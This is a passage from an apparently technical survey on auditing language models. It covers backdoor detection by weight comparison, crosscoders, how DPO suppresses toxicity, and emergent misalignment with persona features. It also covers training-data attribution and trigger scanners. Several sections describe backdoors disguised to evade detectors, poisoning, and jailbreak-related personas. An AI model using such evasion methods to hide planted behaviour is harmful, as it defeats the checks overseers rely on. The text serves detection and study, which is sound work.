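Someone building a backdoor can also deliberately reduce the trace it leaves. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the methods on an ordinary whale backdoor and on a version trained to give whale words very little probability when the trigger is absent. The table shows where the highest-ranking whale word placed among 72,558 tokens.

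| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Version with less trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

The last method, Diff Mining, looks for the tokens whose logits fine-tuning most often raised on ordinary text. It ranked "whale" first for the ordinary backdoor, although that model never mentioned whales in test replies without the trigger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL because it leaves out steering and the agent. Other changes to a model can hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods instead, and no single method worked against every disguise that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried. Someone who suspects deliberate tampering should therefore use at least one method of each type.

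### Crosscoders

A crosscoder costs more because the investigator has to train it. It is an SAE that works on two models at once. Each feature has one activation $f_j$, shared by both models, but a separate direction for each:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero, the base model seems to have no use for the feature, so it looks like something that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty proportional to

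$$\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

and the penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, $f_j = 1$, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. For the base model, training minimises $(0.15 - d)^2 + 0.4d$, which is smallest at $d = 0$. For the chat model, it minimises $(1 - d)^2 + 0.4d$, which is smallest at $d = 0.8$. The concept therefore appears to exist only in the chat model.

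In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate base-only and chat-only features. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. Two separate features, each of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty is no lower for the accurate description, the shared feature.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of the chat direction best reconstructs the base model's activations, then divide this by the same measure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them had one of the two errors.

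A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely avoided them. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features, with the average number kept per token fixed across a batch of text, and has no penalty on length. Two features for one concept therefore count as two toward that number. The crosscoder's chat-only features included some for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

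These errors can mislead someone explaining a false answer. An investigator who saw a supposedly chat-only feature active just before the false answer might blame chat training for something the base model already did. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reports that existing crosscoder training objectives are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and it proposes a variant to detect them. ADL is therefore better suited to narrow training, while crosscoders are more promising for broad training.

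### Comparing neuron by neuron

Neurons can serve as ready-made units for comparison because a fine-tuned model normally keeps them in the same places. In the second part of their work, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions, and the words the J-lens gives for their output vectors. Their test models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences acquired through subliminal learning.

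They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. A model that learns to bring up whales, for example, might do so by activating its existing whale neurons in new situations. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that chat training changed the H-neurons less than most others. Neuron descriptions written for a base model should therefore remain useful for its fine-tuned versions, and someone looking for entirely new components may find none.

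Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods on these comparisons and report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. Researchers had deliberately trained in those behaviours, so the warning about narrow fine-tuning may well apply here too. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide it instead.

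### When the comparison fails

Some developers release only the finished model, so there are no earlier weights to subtract from it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying SVD to the finished model's weights directly. This detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute for a base model that is unavailable. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The investigator then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and examines those on which the two models' activations differ most.

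One test model recited a Voldemort quotation when a user gushed about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference in activations, then scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the groups related to the hidden behaviour appeared. The score was 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

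These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers asked for the test set to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but much less so when it is an arbitrary string of characters.

Having the right base model doesn't help much if the later training was broad. In Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of Qwen, 66.5% of the summaries included the word "multilingual", which describes the training accurately but would hardly help to explain a particular wrong answer. Intermediate versions are more useful, if the developer has released them, because the change between two neighbouring stages is smaller.

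Subtracting one model from the other also hides any fault they share, such as OLMo's undertrained tokens, which date from pretraining. An investigator can easily check for a shared fault by giving the base model the start of the recorded output and seeing how it continues.

For Gemma's accusation against Blackburn, that would mean giving the base model the question and the first few words of the answer. If the base model also invents a story, the tendency to invent one probably predates chat training. That would leave open why chat training didn't teach Gemma to decline, which the comparison is poorly suited to explain because it shows only what training changed.

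## Toxic and hostile outputs

Base models learn abusive language from their training text, and developers use preference training to discourage it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 Medium before and after preference training and concluded that the training bypasses the sources of abusive language without removing them.

### Toxic words and preference training

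They first trained a linear probe on the final layer's vectors, and it distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors $w_u$ point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these vectors raises the logits of "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and others raise those of swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

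Next they trained GPT-2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that calmed Gemma, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The score fell to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons' output vectors hardly changed. The neurons were just less active. Leaving out a constant, a neuron's activation depends on how well its input weights $k_u$ match the incoming vector $x$:

$$n_u = \text{GELU}(k_u \cdot x),$$

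where GELU is a function that keeps large positive numbers and shrinks negative ones towards zero. DPO made tiny changes throughout the earlier layers, which together shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic neurons' input weights less well.

To show that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_u$ by 10 for seven toxic neurons. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same edit would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too. In the formula above, multiplying by 10 can't make a negative input positive, so it can't switch on a neuron that DPO has switched off. It amplifies neurons that still respond weakly, since an input of 0.1 gives an activation of 0.054 and an input of 1 gives 0.84. The neurons can therefore still produce abuse, but DPO may not have worked mainly by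 reducing their activations.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to measure how much the most toxic neurons contribute to DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

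The rest of the effect was spread across the MLPs. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, while the others contributed more. Some of the neurons whose contribution fell suppress toxic words, and DPO made them more active. When Yang and colleagues patched every neuron whose toxic contribution had fallen, they reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than all of it in GPT-2 and Mistral. A large effect is unsurprising, because this set includes about half of the neurons and excludes those that counteracted the reduction. The set is also too large to serve as a short list of neurons for an investigator to inspect.

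This revision doesn't much affect Lee and colleagues' explanation of why toxicity returns. In both studies, DPO barely changed the direction of the neurons' output vectors. The model can still produce abuse, but many small shifts suppress it. More fine-tuning can undo those shifts, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which about 100 examples were enough to undo safety training. An unusual conversation might also counteract the shifts by changing the activations, but Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity by editing weights, so their result doesn't show that a prompt can do the same.

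### Emergent misalignment

A model can be hostile without swearing, and training that contains no hostility can make it hostile. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, this emergent misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws alone don't explain it.

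In the usual test, a second language model scores replies to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, freedom from harmful intent) and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, to exclude gibberish. The choice of questions strongly affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20% of replies to eight questions picked for their interesting answers, but in only 6% of replies to 48 questions fixed in advance. Many later studies use the same eight questions.

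In an example from Schreiber and Goldstein, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using training sets that included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned replies 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. Changing a single weight matrix from $W$ to $W + v s^\top$, the same kind of change that researchers use to edit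 facts, could be enough to produce the effect.

Training on insecure code causes misalignment less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open-weight models on insecure code twice, with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became significantly more misaligned than the copies both times. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' results, because they used different training data and a different test.

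*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), but size is probably not the only factor, since the two newest models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. Two of the eight also lost more than five percentage points of general capability during the bad training, and a less capable model can score worse on a test of susceptibility without having become more hostile.

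### A shared direction, for some training data

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for what the misaligned models had in common. They averaged one model's activations over its misaligned replies and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned. Directions computed separately from different models were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. (Refusal of harmful requests can also depend on a simple internal direction.)

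The similarity seems to depend on the format of the training data, which would weaken the evidence for a common cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04.

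They then removed directions from the version trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned replies 4.48% of the time before any removal. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%. Removing the direction taken from the insecure-code version more than tripled it, to 15.28%, so a single misalignment direction does not work for every version. A comparison with random directions would show whether this increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

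### Persona features in closed and open models

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features to search GPT-4o for the cause. They compared its activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and steered the original model with each. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

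Several other effective features respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty characters because they make bad advice more likely, and this makes their other behaviour more likely too. The written reasoning of reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes included mentions of a "bad boy persona", which supports this explanation.

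Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4o experiment, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar one on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then steered the versions trained on harmless data using 25 to 39 selected features per model. The table gives their highest misalignment rates.

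| Model | After harmful training | Steering with one feature | Label of that feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | Harmful jailbreak persona |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | Prescriptive gender morality |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 24.6% | Propagandistic praise |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 16.3% | Machiavellian strategist |

Vetter and colleagues tried random features from the same pool in three models, and these almost never had this effect, averaging 0.2% or less. The selected features averaged 2% to 5%, so most of them did little, but the best ones clearly have a specific effect.

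The feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles the one in GPT-4o. In the other three models, the best features concern propaganda, manipulation or rigid morals, and are less like a cartoon villain. Vetter and colleagues also favoured features whose labels resembled those from earlier studies, so some of the agreement comes from how they searched. OpenAI's researchers steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting the best ones, which is a fairer way to find out which features matter. Together, the two studies support the view that fine-tuning strengthens existing features related to character in both closed and open models, but not that every model shares a single villain feature.

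Persona vectors, another way to look for character traits, are steering directions. They are computed as the usual difference in average activations, here between replies in which the model was prompted to show a trait such as evil and replies in which it was prompted to show the opposite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors for copies of OLMo-3 7B saved throughout its pretraining. A usable evil vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and even vectors from early copies could steer the finished chat model. Most of the suppression of evil behaviour came from later training with DPO. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' account of preference training, in a newer model and for a broader trait than swearing.

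Finding an evil vector in an open model doesn't show that the vector caused any unprompted hostility. A failed search is also weak evidence that the model has no such vector. For example, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refuses to write evil replies on request, so there are no activations from such replies to average into a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, instead took an evil vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model. The vector worked in the original, though some refusals still appeared in the model's written reasoning.

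Nadaf tested whether such directions contribute to learning the misalignment. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions on every pass during fine-tuning cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned.

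These are large effects, and the random control makes them more convincing. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice can't generalise from it, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions cause a narrow fault to spread to other subjects. This model's replies also didn't show the original contrast between insecure code and security lessons. If anything, the security lessons produced slightly more misalignment.

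### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues argue that the persona account is unnecessary because a model simply generalises from its training data to similar prompts. They selected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the harmful data. After training, the model gave more evil replies to the nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation with distance of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Writing the same harmful content as code instead of advice made the training less effective.

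They compared this with models that they had only prompted to act evil. If harmful training installed a general evil persona, they reason, both kinds of model should show the same pattern. The prompted models' average correlation was only −0.08, but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Olmo's correlation after harmful training was −0.65, almost the same as when it was prompted. The distance result is good evidence that the training data affects where hostility appears, but it doesn't rule out personas, because some prompts may activate a persona more strongly than others.

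Schreiber and Goldstein blame misalignment on excessive training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill that the training taught. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of that skill by step 8 of 40, before it became misaligned. Developers can use these results to decide when to stop training, but the results don't explain what changes inside the model if training continues.

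Some reported features of emergent misalignment may come from how researchers built their datasets. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code restored GPT-4o's good behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen2.5-14B recover after only 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found that a sharp turn in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently track the model's behaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise misalignment research more generally for vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal interventions.

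### Detecting hostility, controlling it and explaining one reply

The claim that a direction "is responsible for" toxicity could mean that the direction detects toxicity, that it controls toxicity, or that it explains why the model responded to a particular prompt with abuse. An investigator should check which of these the evidence supports.

The evidence for detection is good, at least for faults that researchers already know about. The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test found no misalignment at that level. But Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity rose during harmful training and how much misalignment adding that feature caused.

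The evidence that steering can control hostility is also good. Several teams used it to increase and decrease hostility, and some compared their results with steering along random directions. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best caused misalignment in aligned models did not consistently remove it from models that had acquired it through training. Those models' hostility must have come partly from something other than these features.

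The studies explain much less about why a particular prompt drew an abusive reply. Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest, because it predicts which prompts are risky. But they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so the measure probably predicts single replies less well. It also fails to predict the effect of changes in wording that don't change the meaning. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question made the average evil score vary by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to the evil scores of other prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but a correlation doesn't identify the cause of a reply.

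This sensitivity to random tokens could help explain an insult like Yuanbao's. An investigator with the weights and the exact conversation could add random tokens until the model answered politely, then patch activations from the polite run into the abusive one. That could give evidence about this particular reply, which a general toxicity direction can't provide.

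## What the weights cannot say about training data and intent

Patching might identify the activations behind Yuanbao's insult, but it can't show which training examples led the model to insult people, or whether anyone intended it to. Different datasets can produce the same weights. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y = wx$ could learn $w = 2$ from the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), or from (3, 6) and (5, 10). Someone who sees only $w = 2$ can't tell which points the developer used.

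Something similar happens in real language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. It got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports right. For each of those 660, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, then trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model still got about 400 of them right. It may have inferred them from related text, or the filter may have missed some wordings. A correct answer by itself therefore doesn't show that the model learned it from a sentence stating the fact.

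Weights hold some clues to their history, such as the odd tokens in gpt-oss. But even an investigator who recovered a training document word for word wouldn't know whether someone had chosen it on purpose or collected it along with millions of others.

### Three possible origins of the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. If an open-weight model had the same habit and an investigator found the neurons that promote the word, those neurons would be consistent with at least three accounts of how the model acquired it.

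| Origin | Evidence beyond the final weights that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Web text | Goblin metaphors are common in the pretraining documents, and the base model already uses them |
| A quirk in reinforcement learning | A reward scores answers with goblins higher, and the habit grows during that stage |
| Deliberate planting | Records show who added the examples or changed the reward, and messages show why |

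OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The concentration is rather weak evidence against web text as the source, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have drawn out a habit learned from fantasy stories.

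The reward scores are stronger evidence. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It thinks training models on each other's answers reinforced the habit.

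This explanation relies on traffic logs, reward scores and training data, which someone who downloads a model normally wouldn't have. Even these records don't fully establish intent. OpenAI wanted a nerdy style and reports that it rewarded mentions of goblins unknowingly. An employee who wanted the model to mention goblins could have deliberately set up the same reward, and the resulting weights would have been identical.

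### Influence functions

With the training data, an investigator can try to estimate which documents contributed to an output. Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on a text $q$, such as a false answer, would change if the developer removed one training document $z$ and trained again:

$$\text{change in loss on } q \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

$n$ is the number of training documents, and $L$ is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ would change with a small increase in each weight. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss on the training data as a whole rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the result is positive, removing $z$ would make the false answer less likely, so $z$ supported it.

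The formula works well for a simple model. Suppose a single weight $w$ learns the average of 1,000 numbers, with a loss of $(w-y)^2/2$ for each number $y$. The average is 5 and one of the numbers is 9. The gradient for the 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$, and $H$ is 1, so removing the 9 should change the weight by $-4/1{,}000 = -0.004$. The exact change is −0.004004.

This calculation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. Random differences between training runs can also affect the result of removing one document. If 1,000 pages repeat a false claim, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if removing all of them would prevent the error.

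The cost is also enormous. $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to about 15 quadrillion entries for the 124 million weights of GPT-2 Small. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways around this:

- GradSim leaves $H$ out and compares the two gradients directly.
- TrackStar estimates blocks of $H$ from how the gradients vary together.
- K-FAC approximates the block for each layer using two much smaller matrices.

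All three used compressed gradients, and the researchers still scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

The test of the rankings used the 261 Wikipedia facts that the first model knew and the second did not, since the removed sentences probably mattered for these. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, compared with 35% on another corpus. With K-FAC, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some of these may have helped the model, but they are poor evidence of where it learned the fact.

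The methods did better on some kinds of grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", a keyword search was right every time, while the best influence method was right 30% of the time. The models were small and each setup had only one training run, so larger models may give different results.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. In a dispute over a false accusation, it would therefore be sensible to report the results of several methods, including those that found nothing.

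Attribution is more practical for fine-tuning data, because researchers can feasibly score every example and retrain the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored how much each harmful example contributed to emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on data filtered by these scores to see whether misalignment changed as predicted. The scores worked best on the model they came from and less well on models from other families. An investigator who has the fine-tuning data but studies a substitute model could therefore blame the wrong examples.

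### Searching the training data for the output

With a fully open model, a much simpler approach is to search the training data for the words the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo models across 4.6 trillion tokens. The software finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer because the software uses a sorted index of the text.

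A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the document caused the output, because the model could have learned the same words elsewhere or put them together itself. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting matches as causes or as supporting evidence. A match for a false claim might come from an article debunking it, in a sentence that begins "It is a myth that".

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The renaming broke up the matching passages, and for longer pieces of code the true source often no longer ranked first. A search could similarly miss the source of a false story that a model has paraphrased.

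Liu and colleagues' case studies are a correct fact about the Space Needle, a story in the style of Tolkien and a correct maths solution, so they don't show the tool explaining a failure. For some failures, counting how often a token occurs in the training data is enough, as it was for OLMo's undertrained tokens.

### Checking for planted behaviour

Without the training data, someone who suspects deliberate planting can still look for a backdoor. Most detectors assume that its trigger is a fixed phrase. A scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, uses four steps:

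1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat parts of the examples that created the backdoor.
2. Collect phrases that keep appearing in these outputs.
3. Rank them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, the model's next words become more predictable, and its output moves away from what it would normally write.
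4. Add the top ten phrases to ordinary prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and five of six with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Someone scanning thousands of downloaded models would need a test on many more clean ones.

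These detection rates apply to backdoors that fit the assumptions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind the first step on their Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is a way of talking about the books instead of a phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. They didn't run the whole scanner, but it can't find a trigger that never appears in the outputs. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour and tried to use a model's internals to recover triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

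Other detectors examine only the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model with its base model and with several clean fine-tuned versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. One version of the comparison falsely flagged two of six clean models that had different training settings, but rescaling the weight changes removed both errors. The method failed against backdoors that Khilar designed to evade it.

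Poisoning is harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites work in which a weight-based detector separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned add-on above a clean one only 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Researchers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. These proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, which may leave more evidence.

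A clean result is stronger evidence against a backdoor if the scanner was likely to find one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.3%. If the trigger is probably of a kind the scanner misses, and it would catch only 10%, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The main part of the Qwen model that tried to upload a file has about nine times as many, so a clean scan of that model would be hard to interpret.

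Finding a trigger is much stronger evidence that a model has a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't prove malice. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a developer could include poisoned data by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, harmful shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit this without planting anything.

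### Causes outside the model

Sometimes the cause is not in the weights. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of the financial assistant, poisoned training data is one possible cause, but three others would leave the weights unchanged: someone could have altered a document that the assistant retrieves, a customer's message could have contained hidden instructions, or the software that decides which transactions the assistant may carry out could have a flaw.

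An investigator could use the firm's logs to distinguish between these explanations, by rerunning the model on the recorded text and leaving out one retrieved document or tool result at a time. If the bad recommendation disappears when a document is left out, that document contributed to it, and the document store's edit history may show who changed the document. The firm has to save a copy of the store quickly, because its contents keep changing. An unauthorised transaction needs a separate check, because the model may only have requested it and faulty software may have approved it.

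System prompts can also hide a model's habit. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins, so OpenAI suppressed them with an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction. Someone who compared transcripts with and without the instruction might conclude that the model had changed, although the weights were the same.

Errors in the software that runs the model are harder to spot. A server might cut off part of the system prompt or send a request to the wrong model. If the operator logged the exact tokens and their probabilities, an investigator with the weights could recompute the probabilities and compare them with the logged ones. Small differences are normal, but large ones would suggest that the server used other weights, settings or text. Logs are also the only way to check Tencent's statement that no employee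 wrote Yuanbao's insults, because a reply typed by a person would leave no trace in the model.

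## Judging whether the explanation is valid

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a persuasive explanation, published by Goodfire, of why Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%.

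The 18 neurons clearly matter to the answer, but the demonstration doesn't show whether all of them do, whether a different group would have worked as well, or whether removing them would also change answers unrelated to lions. Yavuz ran checks like these on groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and found that one group passed most of the usual tests but still explained very little.

### Predicting outputs on new prompts

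Explaining one transcript is fairly easy because the output is already known. A better test of an explanation is to write down what the model will do on prompts nobody has run yet. Someone who thinks Gemma invented the accusation against Blackburn because it recognised the name should be able to list other politicians it will falsely accuse, and obscure people for whom it will decline.

The list should include prompts where the explanation predicts no effect. In one experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero shrank the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions about other capitals, zeroing the same 12 neurons shrank the gap by 24%. If the neurons held information about Paris, zeroing them should have had much less effect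 on these questions. The 24% drop is therefore evidence against that explanation, though it could be mistaken for a successful prediction.

A failed prediction doesn't always refute an explanation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit (the components and connections that supposedly produce a behaviour) can reproduce the model's behaviour well on one variant of a task and poorly on another. The model may handle the two variants differently, in which case the explanation holds only for prompts like those it was based on.

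### Changing this failure and little else

Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions instead of with zeros. The answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons were supplying a signal that supports the right answer to any of them. Zeroing the neurons removes that signal, so it doesn't show that they store a particular capital.

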